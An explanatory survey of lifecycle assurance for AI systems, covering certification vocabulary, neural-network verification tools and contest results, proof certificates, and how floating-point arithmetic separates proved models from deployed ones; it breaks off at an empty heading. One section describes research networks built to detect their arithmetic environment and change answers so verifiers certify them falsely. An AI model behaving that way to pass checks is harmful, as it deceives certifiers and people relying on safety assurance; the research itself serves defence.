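# Lifecycle assurance for AI systems: proofs, monitoring logs and uncertainty measures as evidence for certification and audit

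## Claims, evidence and the life of an AI system

Lifecycle assurance is the work of justifying the claim that an AI system is fit for a stated use. It continues from design through operation and every later update. The practice comes from safety engineering, where makers of aircraft, medical devices and industrial machinery have long had to give regulators reasons for relying on their products. When the product contains a trained model, three kinds of evidence provide much of the justification. A formal proof shows mathematically that a model of the system meets its specification for every input in a stated set. A log records the system's inputs, outputs and events in time order during operation. An uncertainty measure is a number or a set that indicates how wrong an output, or an estimate of performance, may be.

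Certifiers and auditors want to know how an AI system will behave when it runs in the future. A proof applies to a mathematical description of the system, an uncertainty measure to a test set, and a log to a past period. Most of the difficulty in using this evidence lies in showing what it implies about the running system.

### Terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a joint standard of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and the engineers' association IEEE. It defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. For example, a landlord wants to rely on a smoke alarm without lighting a fire to test it, and assurance is whatever justifies that reliance.

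In the standard, a claim is a true-or-false statement about one clearly defined property, with limits on the property's value, the conditions, the period the claim covers and the remaining uncertainty. "This alarm works" is too loose to qualify. A claim about the alarm could be that in at least 999 of 1,000 trials the siren sounds within 30 seconds of smoke reaching a set density, indoors, between 0 and 40 °C, for ten years after manufacture. Evidence is the data used in an argument to support a claim, such as timings from a laboratory's smoke chamber. An assurance case is the structured argument that connects the evidence to the claim.

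A specification states precisely what the system must or must not do, so that someone can check the system against it. The alarm's specification includes the smoke density and the 30 seconds. ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguishes confidence that the specified system meets real needs from confidence that the system, as built and operated, meets the specification. For example, an alarm can sound on time in every trial, as specified, and still fail to wake a deaf tenant.

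The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions for which the makers designed the system. The alarm's ODD is indoor rooms between 0 and 40 °C, which excludes an unheated garage in January. Carmakers apply the term to the whole system, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "operational design domain" for the more detailed conditions of the learned component.

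ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) is the reference for official checking. Conformity assessment is any demonstration that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements, whether by the maker, a buyer or an outsider. For example, a manufacturer may test a batch of smoke alarms in its own smoke chamber. Certification is a narrower term for a formal decision by an authorised, independent body that the product or organisation meets the requirements, such as the decision behind the certification mark on an alarm's casing. A maker that vouches for its own alarm issues a "declaration" instead. An audit is an examination of a system, its records or its maker against stated criteria by someone other than the people who built it, such as an insurer's inspector who reviews the alarm factory's test records. ISO/IEC uses the word more broadly to include a company's internal audits,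 even those done by an outside consultant under the company's control.

The same standard distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. (Engineers use these words differently, and "formal verification" means checking a mathematical model against its specification.) An auditor can verify the smoke-chamber timings, but can only validate a claim about how the alarm will perform over the next ten years.

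### Why learned systems strain older practice

Aviation shows the strain clearly because its older practice is so strict. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), of Airbus and the University of Toulouse, describe that practice in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*. Engineers write the requirements, program the software by hand and keep links in both directions between requirements and code, so that every line of code on board has a requirement to justify it.

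A network that finds runways in camera images breaks this arrangement at the start, because nobody can write down every way a runway may look in all weather and lighting and through each sensor's defects. Developers instead collect millions of images and hope that the data will complete the requirements. Training then produces a long arithmetic expression of weights and biases, none of which traces back to a requirement. Training may also have introduced behaviour that nobody intended, and reviewers cannot look for it the way they look for lines without a purpose in ordinary code.

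An aircraft system must perform its intended function under all foreseeable conditions. Vidot and colleagues expect this rule to stay the same, at least for models that finish learning before installation. But the standards that explain how to demonstrate compliance fall short, and in February 2026 Werner and colleagues wrote that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems.

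Safety requirements change form when they are applied to a trained model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a crossing. From 50 metres away, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. For the trained model, this becomes a rule that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the entire pedestrian. Anyone can check that rule on a labelled image. The rule does not describe what a pedestrian looks like. The model learns that from the training images alone, so the quality and coverage of those images become part of the safety case.

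Testing cannot close the gap by sheer volume. A small grey-scale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take about 10 to the power of 24,082 forms. Nearly all of them are noise, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to try. Write *r* for a model's error over all possible data and *r̂* for its error on a sample. Vidot and colleagues note that nobody can compute *r*, and that learning theory offers a bound in its place:

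Pr(|*r* − *r̂*| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and ε is the permitted gap, which depends on the model's complexity, the sample size and δ. The sample therefore supports the claim that the gap is probably small, if future cases come from the same source.

No finite test set fully covers conventional software either, but engineers can also trace its code to its requirements. For a trained network, tests and whatever proofs engineers can obtain must provide assurance that used to come from reading the code.

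After approval, makers retrain and replace models, and the surroundings can change while the model stays the same. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. Their predictions are highly sensitive to each hospital's criteria for admission, which vary with demand and capacity. A shortage of beds therefore alters the mix of patients the model is used on, even if nobody has changed the software. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a system's makers built or tested it on and the data it receives in use.

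Older practice has tools for handling change. ISO/IEC defines surveillance as the repetition of conformity assessment to keep a certificate or declaration valid, and allows the issuer to suspend or withdraw it. These tools help only if somebody notices that something relevant has changed. ISO/IEC/IEEE leaves out the assurance of services operated and managed on an ongoing basis, and many AI models reach customers as such services.

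In a concept paper of March 2024, EASA proposed "learning assurance" as an extension of the older methods. The term covers all planned and systematic actions that show, at an adequate level of confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, that the component meets its requirements, and that it handles new and disturbed inputs. The guidance applied only to models "frozen" at approval, and EASA would not at first accept learned components at the most critical assurance levels. The successor, which EASA (2026) opened for comment, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present.

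### A drone that turns away from other aircraft

An invented example helps to distinguish the kinds of evidence. A small drone inspects power lines and must stay clear of other aircraft. A camera and its software estimate the distance to any aircraft in view. A neural network uses that estimate, together with speed and heading, to steer. The specification requires the drone to turn away whenever another aircraft comes within 300 metres.

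Some real designs are similar. Werner and colleagues work with a version of ACAS X, which advises pilots on how to avoid mid-air collisions. ACAS X uses precalculated data that current certified aircraft hardware can hardly store. Neural networks can compress the data, but the compression is lossy, so engineers have proposed a hybrid called Safety Net, which saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct.

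The proof for the drone's steering network shows that, for every speed, heading and true distance in the ODD, the drone turns away from an aircraft within 300 metres, provided that the distance estimate is within 10 metres of the truth. Testing could not establish this for every case. But the proof does not cover estimates that are more than 10 metres out, how often they occur, or aircraft that the camera misses altogether. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that if perception leaves a pedestrian out of the system's picture of the scene, later reasoning can be formally correct about a world that does not exist. The proof also does not establish that turning away is the right requirement, and it may not be if there is a second aircraft on the other side.

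The uncertainty measure covers the distance estimate. Suppose engineers compare the estimates with the true distances in 10,000 recorded encounters and find an error of 10 metres or less in 99% of them. If future encounters resemble the recorded ones, the proof will apply to about 99 in every 100. The figure does not identify the exceptions in advance, and the rate may vary with conditions. If a tenth of the recordings were made at dusk, the overall figure could be 99% even if the error was within 10 metres in every daytime encounter but only 90% of those at dusk. For an operator who flies mainly at dusk, the proof would then apply to a share of encounters much closer to 90% than to 99%.

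The drone's log records each estimate and each turn, and the operator later compares the estimates with the positions that the other aircraft broadcast by radio. This comparison shows whether the estimate was within 10 metres on this flight, in this light and with this version of the software. Aircraft that broadcast nothing are missing from the comparison, and an aircraft that the camera never detected may not appear in the log at all. A log with no violations is also weaker evidence than it seems. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports whether a stated condition holds. According to *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of safety-relevant learned components, such monitoring typically yields a verdict of "violated" or "not violated" and no failure probability. A drone with a 1 in 200 chance of a wrong estimate in each encounter still has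 about a 13% chance of logging no violations over 400 independent encounters.

Zheng and colleagues argue against collapsing such different evidence into a single confidence score, and the drone example supports their view. An assessor cannot average a theorem with a frequency of 99%, but can use the frequency to judge how often the theorem applies and the log to judge whether the frequency still holds.

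### Design, deployment and maintenance

This evidence arises at different times, and later evidence can change how far earlier evidence can be relied on. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), one recent attempt to join the phases, divides the work into design-time, runtime and evolution-time assurance. Its survey of earlier methods finds that those for running systems generally have only weak links to the results of design-time verification. The table uses plainer names for the same three phases.

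| Stage | Evidence that arises | Earlier evidence it can confirm or overturn |
|---|---|---|
| Design: engineers specify, train, prove and test | Specification and ODD, records of the training data, proofs, test results, uncertainty measures | Tests can expose a false assumption in a proof, a gap in the data or a requirement that the model cannot meet |
| Deployment: the system runs in its real setting | Logs, monitor verdicts, incident reports | Logs can confirm or overturn an uncertainty measure, and can show that a proof's conditions did not hold |
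| Maintenance: the maker changes the model, the hardware or the ODD | Change records, repeated proofs and tests, comparisons of old and new versions | Comparisons can show which proofs, measures and logs still apply to the new version |

A log cannot refute a correct proof, but it can show when the proof does not apply. If the drone's estimates are 30 metres off every evening, the theorem about the steering network is still true but no longer applies in the evenings. Zheng and colleagues similarly point out that distribution shift does not necessarily make a system unsafe, but may invalidate the calibration behind one of its thresholds.

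Different changes to the system invalidate different evidence. If the maker fits a new camera, the proof still holds, because its condition concerns only the size of the error and not the device that caused it. The 99% figure no longer applies, and neither does anything in the old logs about the quality of the estimates. If the maker instead retrains the steering network, the proof lapses until someone runs it again. The 99% figure mostly still holds, but not entirely, because a drone that steers differently also sees other aircraft from different angles.

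### Four questions

Under the standard definition, a claim must specify a property of a particular system, the conditions under which the property holds and for how long. Each piece of evidence must meet the same requirements, plus one concerning the people who have to rely on it.

1. Which system is the evidence about? The engineers may have proved their theorem about a network on a workstation, while the drone carries a compressed copy, or last year's version.
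2. Under which assumptions does it hold? For the drone these include the 10 metres, the limits of the ODD and the resemblance between future encounters and recorded ones.
3. For how long does it hold? A new camera ends the life of the 99% figure on a known date. A gradual change in the local air traffic may end it without anyone noticing.
4. Who can check it? An outsider may be able to rerun the proof, but only someone with the recorded encounters can recompute the 99%, and the operator may hold the only copy of the log.

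## Formal proofs about trained models

Most proofs about trained models have the same form as the one about the drone's steering network. Write *f* for the function that the network computes, *D* for a set of inputs and *P* for a condition on the output. The claim is:

For every *x* in *D*, *f*(*x*) satisfies *P*.

For the drone, *D* contains every combination of speed, heading and distance estimate that the proof covers, and *P* is the condition that the drone turns away. Once training ends, the weights are fixed numbers and *f* is a very long but ordinary formula. The claim is therefore either true or false, and a program can try to prove or disprove it.

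Verification tools search for a counterexample, an input in *D* whose output violates *P*. The claim is false if the tool finds one and proved if the tool shows that none exists. If the tool runs out of time first, the claim remains undecided. *D* usually contains too many inputs to check one by one, so a proof must cover whole regions of inputs at once.

### A network small enough to check by hand

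Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)
*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The claim to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method calculates the range of possible values at each step of the network, using the ranges from the step before. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1. By the same reasoning, *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim.

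The bound is loose because the method treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as unrelated. *h*₁ reaches 1 only when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, and *h*₂ reaches 1 only when *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, so no single input brings both to 1.

Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *h*₂ is 0 and *h*₁ equals *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂, then *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ equals *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, and *y* is at most 1 in both, so the claim always holds.

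If the claim had been that *y* never exceeds 0.9, a tool could have returned the counterexample *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0, where *y* is 1.

### Bounds, splits and cost

Practical tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation works layer by layer, computing a range guaranteed to contain each unit's value. If the ranges are too loose to prove the claim, branch and bound splits the problem into parts and computes new ranges for each one. It drops a part as soon as the new ranges prove the claim for that part.

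Tighter bounds save splits. Instead of a fixed number, a tool can use a straight line as the bound. For any *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. In the small network this gives:

*h*₁ ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2
*h*₂ ≤ (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2

Adding the two lines cancels the inputs and gives *y* ≤ 1 without any split. The lines preserve the connection between *h*₁ and *h*₂ that the plain ranges lose. The bound is still loose. For example, when *x*₁ equals *x*₂, the true output is 0, but the bound allows 1. This slack builds up from layer to layer in a deep network, so the tool eventually has to split as well.

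A tool can split on the units, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases, or on the inputs, cutting *D* into smaller boxes. In the example, halving the range of *x*₁ is just enough, because the simple ranges then give *y* ≤ 1.5 in each half. Splitting on the inputs works well when there are few inputs. For an image with thousands of pixels, the number of boxes grows too fast, so tools usually split on the units.

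A complete tool always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time. This is possible for ReLU networks because each unit is either on or off. Once a tool has fixed each unit as on or off, the network is linear, and standard methods for linear problems can settle that case. But a network with *n* units may have 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Good bounds eliminate most of these cases, many at a time, but in the worst case the known methods still take exponential time.

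An incomplete tool may answer "unknown" and still be sound. Soundness requires only that whatever the tool reports as proved is true, so a tool that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless.

### From Reluplex to an annual contest

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed an early form of it into 45 small networks. Each has 300 ReLU units, five inputs that describe the encounter and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which extends a classic algorithm for linear problems with case splits for ReLU units. They used it to check ten properties of these networks. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

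According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), Reluplex was the first solver of its kind designed for deep networks, and it showed that proofs were feasible for small ones. Its running time grew exponentially with the size of the network. Some of the 186 original checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. The same checks are now one of the easier parts of an annual contest, which allows 116 seconds for each.

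Researchers have held the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Participants propose benchmarks and vote on which ones count for the main track. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each instance, which is one network paired with one property. A correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points, no answer scores zero, and a wrong answer loses 150.

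Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network. If the output violates the property, the "proved" verdict counts as wrong. This procedure cannot reveal a mistake that every tool makes, so some benchmarks use instances whose answers their makers already know. In one of these, SoundnessBench, every instance in the 2025 edition had a counterexample, some deliberately hard to find, so any "proved" verdict probably indicated a bug.

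Seven tools completed the 2025 contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds of the kind shown above, adjusts their slopes to tighten them, and splits the problem into smaller cases where necessary. It solved 2,575 instances in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding counterexamples in 1,082.

Because computers round their arithmetic, the same counterexample could break a property on one machine and narrowly fail to break it on another. So the organisers scored the contest twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 0.000001.

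| Tool (2025, main track) | Correct proofs, no tolerance | Correct proofs, with tolerance | Wrong results, no tolerance | Wrong results, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |

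The number of wrong results rose from 62 to 495. All 433 additional wrong results were "proved" verdicts that had counted as correct under the stricter rule. Most came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs instead of computing guaranteed bounds. Its developer describes its "proved" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. Without SobolBox, the number of wrong results rose from 7 to 58.

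Even those 58 are not necessarily false proofs. In the small network, *y* never exceeds 1. But with a tolerance of 0.000001, the input *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0 would pass as a counterexample, because its output of exactly 1 is close enough to a violation. The scoring would then mark a correct proof as wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point more generally, noting that a tolerance changes the problem, so two contradictory answers can both be correct.

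The rule changed for the July 2026 contest. A counterexample must now satisfy the original input constraints exactly. If its output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still receives its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof. The error counts for the two years are therefore not comparable.

The 2026 main track had 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries straight-line bounds without splitting, still solved 1,551.

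The 94% figure does not carry over to networks in general. Participants choose the benchmarks, and nearly a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. One image classifier has 138 million parameters, but only 18 instances use it. In the vision benchmark made for transformers, the design that underlies today's language models, the networks have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues also report a larger experiment with α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Out of 60,000 questions, 2,994 remained unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. For one of the networks, 14% remained unanswered.

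Verification tools still produce wrong results. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for the winner. An early version of a new tool, Agate, had 955, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. False proofs are much worse for a certifier, who cannot detect them from the verdict alone.

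### Certificates that a small program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by feeding it to the network. A "proved" verdict is harder to check because it depends on a long search to rule out every counterexample, and a bug anywhere in that search can make the verdict false. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, consider it close to infeasible to prove mature verification tools correct, because the tools are large and complex. They instead have the tool produce a proof certificate that a much simpler program can check.

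The mathematics comes from the Farkas lemma, a theorem about systems of linear equations and inequalities. A system has no solution exactly when its members can be multiplied by numbers and added up to give an impossible statement such as "−0.5 is at least 0". The multipliers for inequalities must not be negative.

The small network shows how this works. Consider the case *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, and suppose that some input breaks the claim that *y* is at most 1.5. All of the following would then have to hold:

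- 1 − *x*₁ ≥ 0, because *x*₁ is at most 1
- *x*₂ ≥ 0, because *x*₂ is at least 0
- −*h*₂ ≥ 0, because *h*₂ is 0 in this case
- *y* − 1.5 ≥ 0, because the input breaks the claim
- *x*₁ − *x*₂ − *h*₁ = 0, from the definition of *h*₁ in this case
- *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *y* = 0, from the definition of *y*

The left-hand sides add up to −0.5, because all the variables cancel. Numbers that are each zero or more cannot have a negative sum, so no such input exists. The certificate for this case is the list of six multipliers, all of them 1. Checking the multipliers takes one addition, though finding them may take a long search.

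A certificate for a whole network is a tree in which each branching point records a split and each end point holds the multipliers for one case. The checker confirms that the splits cover every possibility, then computes the sum at each end point. It doesn't need the tool's methods for choosing splits or tightening bounds.

Marabou, a verifier that combines linear solving with case splits, could already produce such certificates, but the existing checker for them used rounded arithmetic, and nobody had proved it correct. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language with exact arithmetic and a built-in theorem prover. They also used Imandra to prove that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the system of constraints that certificate describes has no solution.

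The new checker gives more assurance than the old one but is much slower. The tests covered 276 problems about a collision-prediction network with 137 ReLU units and 180 problems about a robot controller with 32. Both checkers accepted every certificate. Marabou took an average of 5.40 seconds per problem for the first network and 5.62 for the second. The old checker took 0.03 seconds or less, and the new one took 24.64 and 26.72 seconds. The new checker thus took more than four times as long to check a proof as Marabou took to find it, on networks far smaller than most in the contest. The tests also left out certificates of 5 MB or more, and some of Marabou's optimisations were turned off.

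Large certificates are also a problem. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) shrinks them by tracing which facts the final contradiction depends on. A verifier learns many facts during its search that the proof doesn't need. The paper's algorithms delete these, then look for further dependencies to remove. The best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

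With a certificate, an assessor no longer has to trust the verifier's search, but still has to trust the software that translates the network into constraints. The theorem about the Imandra checker takes those constraints as given, so if the translation is wrong, the certificate may be a valid proof about a slightly different network. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates for "proved" verdicts, though its organisers name this as a longer-term goal.

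### Safety Nets: checking every point

If *D* is finite and small enough, a program can check every input, and the result is as valid as any other proof. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) apply this method to Safety Nets, the hybrid design for fitting ACAS X into an aircraft computer's memory.

The design depends on the fact that ACAS X already has a table of right answers. Its developers calculated in advance how desirable each advisory would be in each situation, on a grid of distances, angles, speeds and times. The study uses two simplified open-source versions. HCAS advises on turns and VCAS on climbing and descending. The construction has five steps:

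1. Read from the reference table which advisory is best at each grid point.
2. Train neural networks on the entire table. Engineers normally hold back some data to test how a network copes with new cases. Here there are no new cases, so memorising the table is the aim.
3. Run the finished networks at every grid point and compare each advisory with the table.
4. Store every point where they disagree in a lookup table, along with the correct advisory.
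5. In operation, round the current situation to the nearest grid point. A check module consults the lookup table first and runs the network only if the point is not there.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
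| Size of the lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

On the grid, the combined system is guaranteed to agree with the reference table even if the networks are poorly trained, because a worse network only makes the lookup table larger.

Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of the Safety Nets with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need, and with the 512 MB of memory in a current flight computer. This comparison overstates the memory saving, because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than ACAS X. HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points and VCAS about 36.5 million. A plain array with one byte per point would hold the same advisories in about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets occupy. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would reduce the VCAS system to about 20 MiB.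 On these reduced problems, the study provides stronger evidence for the guarantee than for the memory saving.

The study also matches the design to 11 objectives in EASA's 2024 concept paper, some of which it addresses only in part. The three most important are LM-04, LM-10 and IMP-11. Objective LM-04 is to set quantified bounds on how far a model's performance on new data may differ from its performance in tests. For large networks, the statistical bounds from learning theory are usually too loose to be useful. Here the gap is zero on the grid because the check covers every point. Objectives LM-10 and IMP-11 are to verify first the trained model and then the version that will run on board against the requirements. The requirement here is agreement with the table, which the comparison tests at every point.

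EASA's 2026 proposal divides LM-04 into a bound stated in advance and a check made afterwards. Christensen and colleagues say that the Safety Net satisfies the check, but that the statistical bounds are still too loose to serve as the advance bound. The whole mapping is their interpretation of the objectives, and they leave a full mapping to the new proposal for later work.

Real aircraft also fly between the grid points. The original system interpolates between neighbouring points of its table, whereas this Safety Net rounds to the nearest one. The HCAS grid has a bearing every 9 degrees, so the Safety Net treats an intruder 4 degrees off the nose as if it were dead ahead. Its behaviour between points is predictable, but the study does not prove that it is correct. An earlier Safety Net, built by Mathieu Damour and colleagues in 2021, had a stronger guarantee. They divided part of the input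 space into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools, including Reluplex, to check whether the network's advisories were consistent with the table throughout each box. Their study was narrower in scope, with fixed speeds and a single value for the time to closest approach.

The other limitation is that HCAS is a reduced problem. It assumes that both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. A comparable grid for the full system would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, instead of 53,792. The number of errors to store would probably grow too, and Christensen and colleagues warn against using their sizes to estimate those of a certified product.

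### What a proof leaves open

A Safety Net's outputs match its reference table even where the table is wrong. The study calls these outputs "100% correct", meaning that they match the table. Whether the advisories keep aircraft apart depends on how well the table's designers modelled pilots, aircraft and encounters. ACAS X is a favourable case because it has a complete table that experts can examine separately, which most trained models lack.

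Even a sensible property may cover only part of what people care about. Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single advisory, but an encounter consists of many advisories and the movements that follow them. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still steer an aircraft into danger through a series of individually acceptable turns. Some researchers therefore verify the network together with a model of the vehicle. One VNN-COMP benchmark, cersyve, combines a controller, a model of the system's motion and a learned description of a set of safe states. Tools must show that every state in the set meets the safety limits and that the system never leaves the set once inside. This is much closer to what "safe" means, but the tasks have only two to six state variables, and the proof's value depends on how accurate the model of motion is.

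The hardest properties to specify concern the meaning of an image or a sentence. Proving that "if there is a pedestrian in the picture, the network reports one" holds for every *x* in *D* would require defining *D*, the set of all pictures with a pedestrian in them, as a formula over pixel values. As with the runways in camera images, nobody can write such a formula.

Researchers usually work around this by proving local robustness instead, a property they can write down. They take one photograph that a person has labelled and prove that the network gives the same label to every image that differs from it by no more than a tiny amount per pixel. For one classifier in the 2026 contest, the limit is 2 steps out of 255 for each colour value. The network labels 85.37% of 10,000 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove local robustness for 60.28%. Each proof covers only the images close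 to one photograph, so the 60.28% is still an ordinary test result.

Other substitutes describe more realistic changes, within narrow limits. The MetaRoom benchmark covers camera movements, but only on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another approach uses a second neural network to generate the images. In one benchmark, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. A generator network turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variations in the surroundings, into an image for the controller. Tools can then prove claims about a whole range of positions and headings. These proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce, so they do not cover real camera images with puddles or glare if the generator cannot reproduce those features.

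Text poses the same difficulty. One of the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The benchmark's makers took known versions of the question, produced variants by altering letters and words or rephrasing the sentence, and converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box containing each group of variants. A tool can prove that the classifier labels every point in a box correctly, but a user may still phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box.

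## Whether the system that runs is the one that was proved

A proof about a trained model usually treats it as a function over real numbers, which have unlimited precision. The program on the drone uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round the rest. It therefore computes a slightly different function, and the proof may not hold for it. The operator may also have loaded a different network, so an auditor needs evidence of which model ran.

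### How rounding changes a network

The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give this sum as an example:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 in 32-bit floating point, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, but gives 1 in 64-bit. The order of operations also matters, since computing 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in 32-bit.

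Each unit in a network adds up many products, often in an unspecified order. Graphics processors (GPUs) split a long sum into parts, add the parts in parallel and combine the results. *CoRun* (2026) explains that the split can depend on the batch size, the number of inputs processed together. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, does not record the order of operations. Some software also chooses its algorithms while running, according to the workload. Two machines can therefore load identical files and compute different numbers.

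Differences between real and floating-point arithmetic are usually tiny, but they can break a proved property. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, which some networks use in place of S-shaped functions called sigmoids because it takes less computation. SoftSign divides *x* by |*x*| + 1, and over the real numbers it never decreases as *x* grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it equals 0.9375 at *x* = 15 but falls to about 0.93749994 near *x* = 15.000003. A correct proof that the formula never decreases therefore does not hold for the program.

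### Networks altered to mislead verifiers

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier has theoretical soundness if everything it reports as proved is true of the network computed with exact real numbers. It has practical soundness if those results are also true of the network as deployed, for every precision and order of addition that may occur when it runs. They prove that the main forms of bound propagation can have theoretical soundness without practical soundness.

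To demonstrate the difference, they also made five altered versions of a handwritten-digit classifier. Each version detects a feature of the arithmetic used to run it and changes its answers accordingly. Two respond to precision and three to the order of addition. One of the precision-sensitive networks labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. One of the order-sensitive networks, run on a GPU with the same weights both times, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

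Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would not have certified any of the images. Every configuration caught the easiest order-sensitive network, and four caught the next one, which the researchers attributed to luck. None caught the hardest order-sensitive network or the precision-sensitive one.

The precision failure is the more worrying of the two, because 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic are both common. The hardest order-sensitive network didn't misbehave in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so that failure concerns possible orders of addition that nobody observed.

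Ordinary networks seem much less exposed. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a formally verified tool that certifies local robustness in real arithmetic. On three normally trained image classifiers, a search found no false certificates for test images at the usual perturbation sizes. False certificates existed only for perturbations of about two millionths or less.

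Murray then altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors about a million times. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the tool still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a classifier of small colour photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false. The tool did not account for rounding, so it could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals. Ignoring rounding is therefore probably a minor risk for a network from a trusted maker, but a certifier who receives weights from an unknown supplier has less reason to accept that risk.

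### Ways to close the gap

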